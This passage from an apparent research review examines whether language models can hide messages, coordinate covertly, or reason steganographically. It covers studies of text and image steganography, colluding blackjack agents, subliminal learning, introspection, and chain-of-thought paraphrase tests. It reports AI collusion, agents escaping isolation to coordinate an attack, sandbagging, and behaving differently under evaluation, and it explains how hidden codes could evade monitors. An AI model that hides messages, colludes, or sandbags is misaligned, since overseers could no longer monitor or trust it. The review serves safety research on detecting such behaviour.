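| Study and models | Condition | Payload | Result | Level of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motwani and colleagues: GPT-4 | Prompted, with an overseer | A secret between agents | About 26% undetected | Edits to an existing text |
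| *The Steganographic Potentials of Language Models*: best prompted model | Prompted, with an observer | 24 bits | Up to 65% undetected | Whole message, not broken down |
| The same study: open models | Reinforcement learning, code not supplied | 4 bits | Up to 60% | A learned pairing of messages and texts |
| Tailor and colleagues: three small commercial models | Code supplied, reasoning allowed | Phrase of up to 20 characters | 61% to 99% | First letter of each sentence |
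| The same study: the same three models | Code supplied, reasoning allowed | 4 bits | 76% to 100% | Four choices between synonyms |
| The same study: Gemini 3.5 Flash | Binary rule supplied, reasoning allowed | Phrase of up to 20 characters | 83% | Mostly the length or first letter of each word |
| *NEST*: Claude Opus 4.5 | Numbers supplied | Eight single digits | 100% | Placing known numbers in a cover text |
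| The same study: 34 models | Hidden problem to solve | Intermediate results | Worse than filler | Computing and hiding together |

In nearly all the successes, the model chose particular words or letters for particular places. A model with a scratchpad can do this by drafting a sentence and replacing the words that don't fit, without any control over its next-token distribution. The synonym code is closest to the houseplant example, but it only required the model to put the right word in each of four places. None of these tests required a model to use "big" in 60% of its replies and "large" in the rest, so high scores on them are consistent with the sampling failures described earlier.

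## Can two models settle on a code without being given one?

In most tests so far, a prompt or a training set supplied the code. Two deployed models would have to find one themselves, which is harder for the receiver. If the sender overuses "big" and "roughly" in advice about houseplants, the receiver can't detect the signal without a way to identify which words to count.

The receiver could try many codes. If the sender favours one word from each of 20 common pairs of synonyms, there are about a million possible lists. To test them all without getting more false alarms overall, the receiver needs a threshold of about *z* = 6.5 for each list instead of 4. At a 60:40 bias, that takes roughly 1,070 word choices instead of 400, which is quite practical. But if the sender splits a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens at random, there are $2^{50{,}000}$ possible lists, and no receiver could try them all.

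The two models need some reason to consider the same small set of codes. They might have the same weights or similar training, and therefore the same tendencies. They might both pick the most obvious option, known as a focal point. Or they might try codes repeatedly and keep whatever works. An observer who can guess the same small set can search it with the same effort.

### When poor random choices help

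Copies of a model that receive the same question compute the same next-token distribution. Models are bad at random sampling because they collapse onto one answer, which also helps copies match each other without communicating. In Jang and colleagues' test with random numbers from 1 to 100, two copies of Claude Sonnet 4.5 would have agreed every time, and two copies of GPT-4o at least 61% of the time.

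Models from different companies can also match. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-4o had the same number as their most common answer, so they would agree about 71% of the time, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 would agree with neither. GPT-5.4 varied its answers more, so two copies of it would agree at most 11% of the time. These figures assume that both models get an identically worded question, which usually wouldn't happen in separate conversations.

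### Messages hidden in pictures

*How does Fable 5.1 hide messages in images?* (Kezin, 13ryanC and colleagues, October 2026) tested whether a model could read a code that nobody had agreed on in advance. Claude Fable 5.1 draws by writing SVG, a text format that lists shapes with their positions, sizes and colours. The researchers gave it 50 short messages and asked it to hide each one in an ordinary-looking picture, but did not suggest a method. Another copy of Fable, in a new session, then received each finished picture without the SVG file and had to find any message in it.

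*Anthropic's AI Hid a Secret Message in the Stars* (Dellinger, 2026) reports that the second copy of the sending model read 39 of the 50 messages and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra read 44. Fifty pictures are too few to show that Astra is the better reader, but its score shows that the reader didn't need the same weights as the sender. It also didn't need to favour the same techniques, since Astra preferred different ones when it hid messages itself.

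Fable's choices were fairly predictable. In 33 of the 50 pictures, it used the heights of a row of similar objects, and 23 of those were night skylines. The messages also helped the reader, because a readable sentence shows that the decoding rule is right. A string of 40 letters and spaces could carry 190 bits if every character were random, but English carries perhaps one or two bits per character, so a wrong rule would almost never produce a sensible sentence. A reader can therefore try one rule after another until a sensible sentence appears, which wouldn't work if the hidden message were only a yes or no.

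This test required exact placement but no control over frequencies. Fable worked at maximum reasoning effort and wrote every number in the file itself. A skyline also looks normal with buildings of almost any height, whereas only a few words fit at each point in a sentence about watering plants. The result is therefore weak evidence about what Fable could do with word choices in prose.

Strong models can work out a good deal about an unfamiliar format. In *What Did Astra See?*, Eam and Skye (2026) gave Astra the raw colour values of a small picture as a list of numbers, without the picture's width or height, and let it use tools only to open the file. Astra correctly guessed that the picture was probably the jack of spades, and did so again when they changed the width to a less obvious number. The picture came from Wikipedia, so its subject may have been familiar. Anything that helped Astra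 read the pictures would also help an observer.

But an observer has to look for a message to find one. In the hidden-message test, both readers were told to search for one and could use Python. Dellinger mentions a user who needed quite leading prompts to get either model to find the message in one of the published pictures.

### Learning from success and failure

If the two sides share a secret key, even an obvious code can protect the content of a message. In a one-time pad, the sender combines each message with a random key used only once. If the method of combining them is suitable, someone who knows the method but not the key learns nothing about the content from the result.

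*Scales of AI Covert Communication* (Ding, Engels and Yang, 2025), a student project at MIT, tested whether two models could agree on such a procedure. In each of 20 rounds, both models received the same key, a number from 1 to 32, and the sender also received a message in the same range. The sender chose how to combine the two numbers, and the receiver tried to recover the message from the result and the key. Both then learned only whether the receiver had succeeded, and each could see its own past attempts.

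Two copies of Gemini 2.0 Flash succeeded 40% of the time at the start and 95% of the time after 20 rounds. When they could return a Python expression for software to evaluate, they started at 55% and reached the same level. Guessing would succeed about 3% of the time, so the models had much of their agreement before any feedback. The prompt encouraged this by telling each model to choose the procedure an arbitrary partner would most likely use, and only a few simple operations are obvious candidates.

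Some of the early success was probably luck. One popular choice was XOR, which compares two binary numbers digit by digit and gives a 1 wherever they differ. XOR and addition give the same result whenever the two numbers have no 1 in the same place, so a sender that used XOR and a receiver that assumed addition would still succeed for about 24% of pairs in this range.

Two models can also fail to settle on the same procedure despite feedback. If both are choosing between the same two procedures and both switch after every failure, they will keep choosing different ones. The prompt included a warning about this and a suggestion to sometimes repeat a procedure, which Ding and colleagues thought helped significantly. The 95% therefore came from feedback plus some advice on how to coordinate.

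Without Python, Gemini and Llama 3.3 70B did worse together than either did with a copy of itself. This differs from the picture test, where a model from another company read the messages at least as well. The likely reason is that a wrong decoding rule here gives another number in roughly the same range, so the receiver can't tell it is wrong. The receiver therefore can't search for the right rule and has to choose the same one as the sender.

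Another experiment in the project suggests how much models gain from what they already have in common. Small neural networks with random starting weights had to learn a one-time pad for a single bit. Training rewarded the sender and receiver for accurate decoding and penalised them when an eavesdropper without the key could also decode the bit. Often the sender ended up sending 0 every time, which conveyed no information. When the researchers fixed either the sender or the receiver to use XOR, the other one learned to match it. Gemini and Llama didn't face this problem because they had already learned the standard procedures.

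Anyone watching would have seen one model send another an encrypted number. The code was arithmetic that the models could work through step by step.

The project's other language-model experiment did require concealment. One copy of Gemini 2.0 Flash hid a secret number in a summary of *Moby-Dick*, another tried to read the number, and a third judged whether the text looked suspicious. A fourth copy proposed the hiding method to both the sender and the receiver and revised it after seeing the scores, so they didn't have to find the same code independently.

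The receiver got 91% of one-bit secrets right, compared with 50% for guessing, and success fell steadily as the secrets grew longer. Ding and colleagues suggest that models could send a longer message by repeating the one-bit method. But at 91% per bit, an eight-bit message would be decoded correctly only 47% of the time without error correction.

Methods that relied on letter or word frequencies did worse than those that used word choice or formatting, and judging by the transcripts, the models often miscounted. This is one of the few direct comparisons between fine statistics and more visible codes, though it comes from a model from early 2025. The models also had little incentive to be subtle, because the summary earned up to ten points for quality and lost only one if the overseer flagged it.

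### Codes that nobody asked for

In all of these experiments, the models had instructions to send a secret. Mathew, Matthews and colleagues showed in 2024 that models can also develop simple forms of steganography because of badly specified training incentives (cited in Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2026, *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*). Standard countermeasures, such as paraphrasing the models' output, did not always stop it.

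Rewarding two models can produce a shared code that neither proposed. Suppose a sender happens to write "big" 55% of the time when the answer to a question is yes and 45% of the time when it is no. A receiver that guesses "yes" whenever it sees "big" will be right 55% of the time. If training rewards both models for correct guesses, it strengthens both habits, and the word becomes a more reliable sign of the answer. If a monitor penalises only the signals it detects, training will favour signals that escape detection.

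Training could in principle produce a code made of slight shifts in frequency, because the models never have to describe the code or count anything. But the 2024 result concerns simple forms of steganography, so it doesn't show that training produces codes that subtle. In the earlier study, which trained an encoder and a decoder together without giving them a code, at most 60% of four-bit messages got through. This suggests that reaching agreement this way is possible but hard.

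### The blackjack players

In a card-game experiment from Oxford, Rose and colleagues told two of the four players at a blackjack table to collude and gave them a private channel in which to agree on a code before play began. The experiment attracted press attention in September 2026. Darth Sahara (2026), in *ИИ-агенты изобрели тайный язык для карточного сговора*, a story on the Russian technology site iXBT, reported instead that the two agents had developed a hidden code "spontaneously".

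During the game, one of the two tracked the cards and used remarks at the table to signal when the remaining deck favoured the players. The other adjusted its bets accordingly. The pair invented a new code for each of 20 games, and the researchers ran another 20 without collusion. The codes consisted of chosen remarks, so the players didn't need to control letter or word frequencies. They also didn't need a focal point or feedback, because they had agreed on the meanings beforehand.

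AI agents have also made private contact of this kind outside the laboratory. According to Oxford Engineering's *How can we tell when AI agents are secretly colluding?*, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found an unsanctioned way to communicate in July 2026. The evaluation organisation METR investigated and found that about 700 of them went on to coordinate an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Agents with an open channel can tell each other what a signal means.

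A private agreement can also make a code much harder to guess than the ones in Fable's pictures. When Claude Sonnet 5 was told to look for suspicious behaviour in the blackjack transcripts, it flagged every game, including the honest ones. Even with the right rule, a monitor can't turn an innocent-sounding remark about the dealer's luck into a readable sentence. It would have to compare the remarks with the cards and bets over many hands, and a game lasted only eight.

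Classifiers that read the players' internal activations did far better. Rose and colleagues trained them on committee discussions in which some members were colluding, then applied them to blackjack without retraining. The best method for each of four open models reached an AUC of 0.99 or 1.00. For Llama 3.1 70B, one method caught every colluding game at a nominal false-alarm rate of 1%, although 20 honest games are too few to measure a rate that low.

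The colluding players also had instructions to collude in their prompts, so the classifiers may have been responding partly to those instructions. The researchers therefore tried the same methods on another group's experiment, in which nobody told the agents to collude. Two agents had to accept or reject each other's work, but a software bug kept their messages too short for either to check the work properly. In 229 of 480 rounds, at least one agent did something the researchers counted as collusion.

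On this task, the five detection methods had AUCs between 0.49 and 0.73, and three of them did no better than chance. The agents stated any collusive reasoning in only 2 of the 229 rounds. Rose and colleagues leave open whether the other rounds involved deliberate collusion or just poor judgement. The agents wouldn't have needed a code in either case, because each could help the other by accepting its work.

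## How can a deliberate signal be told from an accidental pattern?

All language models leave statistical traces in their text, so finding a pattern doesn't show that a model is signalling. If a text used "quietly" so often that *z* = 8, we could rule out chance, but habit would still be a good explanation. The score compares the text with a writer who has no preference for the listed words, so a harmless habit can raise it as much as a secret signal can. A detector with access to the logits found MEC-LLM's hidden messages every time, but unusual logits only show that something is influencing the word choices and don't reveal the reason.

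A model's accidental habits can be strong enough to identify it. *Generative Models Are Self-Watermarked* (Desu, He et al., 2024) uses them to check where a text or image came from, without changing the model or its output. The method has the supposed source regenerate the sample, on the intuition that a model changes its own output less than it changes samples from other sources. Regenerating the sample several times before release makes the fingerprint stronger.

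The model doesn't choose to leave this mark, so despite the paper's title, it isn't the kind of self-watermarking a covert sender would need. But if two copies of a model keep rewriting each other's drafts, their shared habits may become more pronounced with each round, and investigators could mistake this for two agents settling on a code.

### Subliminal learning

Accidental traces can also change how another model behaves. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning, in which a student model acquires a teacher model's trait from data unrelated to that trait. In their main experiment, a teacher instructed to love owls wrote lists of numbers. The researchers removed anything that referred to the trait, then trained the student on the lists. The student, which began as the same model without the instruction, also preferred owls after training. The effect also occurred with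 code and written reasoning.

An accidental pattern can be very strong. In *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, Hadley and Gultepe (2026) collected 30,000 lists for each animal and kept only replies made up entirely of positive whole numbers below 1,000. After training on lists from a teacher model that had been given an instruction about an animal, Llama 3.1 8B named that animal almost every time.

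The signal in each number can still be tiny. If each number gives only about 0.001 bits of evidence about the teacher's trait, as much as one word choice with a 52:48 bias, then 10,000 lists of ten numbers contain more than 100 bits, far more than it takes to identify one animal.

Cloud and colleagues had other models judge the data and also tried putting examples in a model's prompt, but neither method revealed the trait. To pick it up, the student has to train on the lists, and it usually has to start from the same weights as the teacher. Fable's pictures, however, could be read as well by a model from another company as by a copy of Fable.

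### Why number lists can carry a trait

One early explanation for how student models acquire a teacher's trait was that some tokens are entangled, so that raising the probability of "owl" also raises the probability of a particular number. Schrodi and colleagues later found that students still acquired the trait when trained without the entangled tokens. They traced most of the signal to a small number of positions where teachers with different traits would choose different tokens.

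In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) studied how the trait passes from the teacher to the student. An instruction such as "You love cats" shifts a model's activations, the numbers it computes between input and output. They averaged this shift across many prompts to get a steering vector, a fixed set of numbers that they could add to the activations or remove from them.

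Removing the vector from a teacher that still had its instruction stopped the teacher's lists from passing on the trait. A model with no instruction produced lists that passed on the trait once the vector was added. Training also shifted the student's activations in much the same direction as the vector, and undoing that part of the shift removed more than half of the student's new preference.

On this account, the teacher's numbers are slightly easier to predict for a model with the vector added, so each training step moves the student slightly towards having that vector. The same vector has different side effects in a different model. In tests with vectors for four animals and six emotions, adding OLMo's own vectors to OLMo made it worse, on average, at predicting numbers that Qwen had written, which helps explain why the trait rarely passes between models.

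The account also predicts which traits will fail to transfer. Adding the vectors for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs didn't change Qwen2.5 7B's preferences, and students didn't acquire preferences for those animals from number lists. However, students in these experiments acquired traits only when the researchers trained a small set of added parameters, not when they trained all the weights.

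Hadley and Gultepe tested whether the link between animals and numbers is based on meaning. For example, a teacher that prefers cats might write more nines because cats are said to have nine lives. If the link is based on meaning, adding random noise to the weights should weaken it. If it comes from arbitrary quirks in the weights, noise should strengthen it by adding more quirks for the teacher and student to share. When they added the same noise to the teacher and the student, the change in preference grew by a factor of 1.9 in Gemma 2B and 1.3 in Llama 3.1 8B. This favours the explanation based on quirks, although noise might also make a model's preferences easier to shift in general.

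The two studies disagree about students whose teachers had a written instruction. Blank and colleagues found the teacher's vector in these students, while Hadley and Gultepe found a matching vector only when they had used a vector to create the teacher's preference. The results may differ partly because Blank and colleagues looked for the shift that the instruction itself causes, whereas Hadley and Gultepe looked for one they had derived from prompts like "Tell me about cats". But Hadley and Gultepe also failed to train a working vector directly on the instructed teachers' lists, so the steering account may not cover every model.

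### Transmission without control

In these experiments, the teacher is not instructed to pass on its trait or rewarded for doing so. It also gets no feedback from the student, so it has no way to learn which numbers pass the trait on. The experiments show that the lists transmit information, but not that the teacher can control what it transmits.

The student also often ends up with the wrong trait. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) compared 30 possible traits at a time, such as 30 colours. A teacher that favoured emerald could raise the student's probability of answering "green" by a larger factor than its probability of answering "emerald". In 678 of 900 evaluations, at least one other trait gained more than the teacher's own, and in 508 of these, at least one such trait was closely related to the teacher's.

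A receiver who took the trait with the largest gain as the message would therefore be right about 25% of the time, compared with 3% for guessing. By the formula used for GPT-5.4 mini's hidden bits, this accuracy guarantees only about 0.4 of the 4.9 bits needed to identify one of 30 traits. Each attempt also takes a full training run, usually on 10,000 examples. A receiver who used the whole pattern of gains could do better, but the method would still be a poor way to send a chosen message.

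*Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026) notes that most demonstrations of subliminal learning use tens of thousands of examples. It models the student as estimating the teacher's vector from noisy evidence, where an error that is barely detectable in a single training step can dominate the final result.

A model can even acquire a preference from numbers that no model wrote. In a preliminary note, *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, Long and Paulo (2026) produced numbers with an ordinary random number generator. They estimated how much training on each number would push Llama 3.2 1B towards naming a particular animal, then trained it without 27% of the numbers. Leaving out those estimated to push hardest against "elephant" raised the share of "elephant" answers from 17% to 80%. Leaving out 27% at random had almost no effect.

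The numbers were generated at random, so they held no deliberate message. The researchers added information by choosing which numbers to leave out, and they could calculate each number's effect. A teacher model writing a list of numbers doesn't have those calculations to guide it. The most effective numbers also changed between models, and between training runs of the same model with different random seeds, so a sender would have trouble choosing them in advance.

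### What would count as deliberate?

A deliberate signal should change with the message, appear when the model has an instruction or incentive to send it, and disappear without one. Changing with the message isn't enough by itself. A teacher model told to love owls writes different numbers from one told to love lions, and the difference disappears when researchers remove those instructions. But neither instruction gives the model a reason to communicate its preference, so the difference may be accidental.

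An experiment therefore has to vary the message and the reason for sending it separately. Suppose researchers give a model a random secret bit and ask for advice about houseplants. In half the conversations, the model also has a reason to pass the bit to a reader. The results might look like this (the figures are invented):

| Share of "big" over "large" | Secret bit is 0 | Secret bit is 1 |
|---|---|---|
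| No reason to pass it on | 48% | 52% |
| A reason to pass it on | 40% | 60% |

The four-point difference in the top row could be an accidental effect of having the bit in the prompt. The difference grows to 20 points when the model has a reason to send the bit, and those extra 16 points are the evidence of deliberate signalling. With about 600 independent word choices in each of the four conditions, the result would on average be four standard deviations above zero. The bit has to be random and unrelated to plants, because a bit that meant "this plant is dying" would change the wording of an honest answer too.

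This design also avoids a problem that *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation* raises. Classical tests for steganography compare a suspicious text with a known distribution of innocent text, and nobody has such a distribution for a model's reasoning. In this design, the same model provides the baseline. But the researchers have to control both the message and the reason for sending it, so they can't apply the design to an existing transcript.

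Researchers can also change the pattern and check whether this affects what the model does next. In their work on hidden reasoning, Schulz and colleagues corrupted an intermediate value that a model had hidden in its text, then checked whether the error carried through to later steps. If the error carries through, the model is using the hidden value and not just producing it. Researchers can test a message between two models the same way, by altering it and checking whether the receiver acts differently.

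Passing all these tests wouldn't show that the model had planned anything. The small Llama model switched between red and blue tokens on cue because a researcher had trained it to. We'd have better evidence of planning if a model used a different code when the usual words didn't fit the topic, or stopped signalling when it learned that the reader no longer had the code.

### Can models control their internal states?

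Evidence from inside a model could help, since a model that signals on purpose presumably has to represent the message while it writes about something else. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Anthropic, 2025) tested whether models can do this on request. The researchers asked a Claude model to write a given sentence while thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums", then measured how closely its activations matched a vector that represented the word.

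The models' internal states matched the word more strongly when they were told to think about it than when they were told not to, although the match was above its usual level even then. Offering a reward for thinking about the word worked about as well as a direct instruction. All the models tested showed the effect, including the weaker ones. This meets part of the standard for deliberate control, because the internal state responds to both instructions and incentives.

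In Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the representation of a word the model was told to think about faded to its usual level by the final layer, so it had essentially no effect on which words the model wrote. A covert sender would need the representation to last to the final layer and shift the logits by a small, suitable amount. The mechanism may be simple. The paper suggests that the instruction may mark the word as important, so that the model attends to it more while writing.

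Asking the model whether a pattern was deliberate would be easier than measuring its activations, but another of the paper's experiments shows that the answer might be wrong. The researchers inserted the word "bread" into a reply where it made no sense, and the model then called it an accident. When they also planted a representation of bread in its earlier activations, the model said the word was intended. The model's answer seems to depend on its earlier internal state, and planting a false state was enough to make the answer wrong.

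The paper describes these introspective abilities as "highly unreliable and context-dependent". Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 noticed a planted concept only about 20% of the time, even under good conditions. In *LLM Introspection*, Shiller (2026) repeated such experiments on many models and got fairly messy results, with other factors explaining much of the apparent introspection. His review mainly concerns whether models notice planted concepts, so it doesn't refute the aquarium result, but it is another reason not to rely on a model's own account of why it chose a word.

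### Does the exact wording of the reasoning matter?

Paraphrasing is a simpler test because it keeps a text's meaning while replacing most of its wording. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a document about the model's abilities and safety, compares mathematics scores after training on three kinds of reasoning text. The score was about 0.86 for both the original reasoning and a paraphrased version, and 0.163 for empty reasoning.

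If the original reasoning had carried much of its useful information in a hidden code, paraphrasing should have destroyed the code and lowered the score. The score could have fallen a long way, because training depended on the text and empty reasoning gave a low score. The result is good evidence that the plain meaning of the reasoning contains nearly everything that helps with this kind of mathematics.

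A paraphrasing test can't rule out a small contribution from the wording, because chance differences could hide it. With 500 test problems, for example, two equally good models would often differ by about two percentage points by chance. The test also can't rule out a code that survives paraphrasing, such as a choice between two equally good methods of solving a problem.

The test also can't detect a message unrelated to mathematics. If the reasoning contained a signal meaning "the author is a copy of you", a student could miss it and still get the same score. Subliminal learning could create this problem in practice. Paraphrasing removes a subliminal trait from training data, so a student trained on the original text might acquire a preference that a student trained on the paraphrase lacks, and their mathematics scores wouldn't show it. Researchers would also have to compare the two students'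 preferences and behaviour.

Finally, the result describes what one model's reasoning normally contains, so it doesn't show what a model could hide if it had a reason to. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* presented models' lack of control over their reasoning as reassuring. By November 2026, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* had found that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase this control. In the same study, OpenAI expected reasoning to become harder to monitor as models become more intelligent, so newer models need their own tests.

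### When a failed test proves little

A low score on a signalling test doesn't by itself show whether the model lacks the ability, the test failed to elicit it, or the model deliberately underperformed.

Schulz and colleagues show that results depend heavily on the test. They asked models to track a hidden value through a series of changes while writing about something else. As in *NEST*, hidden reasoning gave no benefit in most settings. When models had to hide a running calculation in answers to ordinary user questions, they got the first few steps right, but then their accuracy fell to chance. Schulz and colleagues think the models worked out those first steps internally and never used the hidden text as a scratchpad.

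The result changed when the cover task was a packing puzzle, whose answer naturally includes many arbitrary choices. GPT-5.5 then tracked a value through 24 changes and got the final answer right 92% of the time, compared with 46% when it had to answer without any written steps (guessing would give 50%). The other eight models still failed. An evaluator who had tried only ordinary questions would have concluded that GPT-5.5 couldn't reason covertly.

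Training made a similar difference. When rewarded only for correct final answers on the puzzle, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B stayed at chance, but the much larger Qwen3.5-397B-A17B reached 100% within 30 steps. The larger model had started to use the code described in its prompt, although the reward didn't directly score its use of the code. Claude models refused the prompts for the other cover tasks, so those experiments don't measure what Claude can do.

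Deliberate underperformance, often called sandbagging, is harder to deal with. Lip (2026), in *Stress-Testing Sandbagging Detection Under Adaptive Attack*, trained small models to fail mathematics problems on cue and found that a detector that caught the original models could miss retrained ones. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, discusses signs of covert underperformance in a leading commercial model. This makes a low score less reliable as evidence that a model can't signal, although doing safety research badly is different from hiding an ability to signal.

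Models may also behave differently when they know they're being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a task, saying that it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The work covers one task unrelated to signalling, and peralice calls it very tentative. But a model that reacts this way might signal in ordinary use and stop during an evaluation. An incentive may also give the model no real reason to signal if the model recognises it as artificial.

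Training a copy of the model can reveal an ability that prompting misses, but it can also create one the model didn't have. *Detecting Steganographic Reasoning Capability via Transfer Learning Effects* (Shiromani and three colleagues, December 2026) proposes looking for existing ability through transfer learning, where training on one task changes how well a model does on another task or how quickly it learns it. A model that already had most of the skills for hidden reasoning might respond differently to related training than a model that had to learn them from scratch.

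This evidence is indirect. A model might learn quickly because it is good at learning in general, or because the two tasks happen to overlap. It might learn slowly because the training settings were poor. Researchers could reduce these doubts by first testing the method on models whose ability they already know, such as copies they have and haven't trained to reason covertly. Even then, a model that acquired the skill in some other way might not show the same effect.

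Sandbagging could also affect training-based tests. If a model never tries the hidden code, reinforcement learning has no attempts to reinforce. Supervised training is less vulnerable to this because the researchers supply the correct answers.
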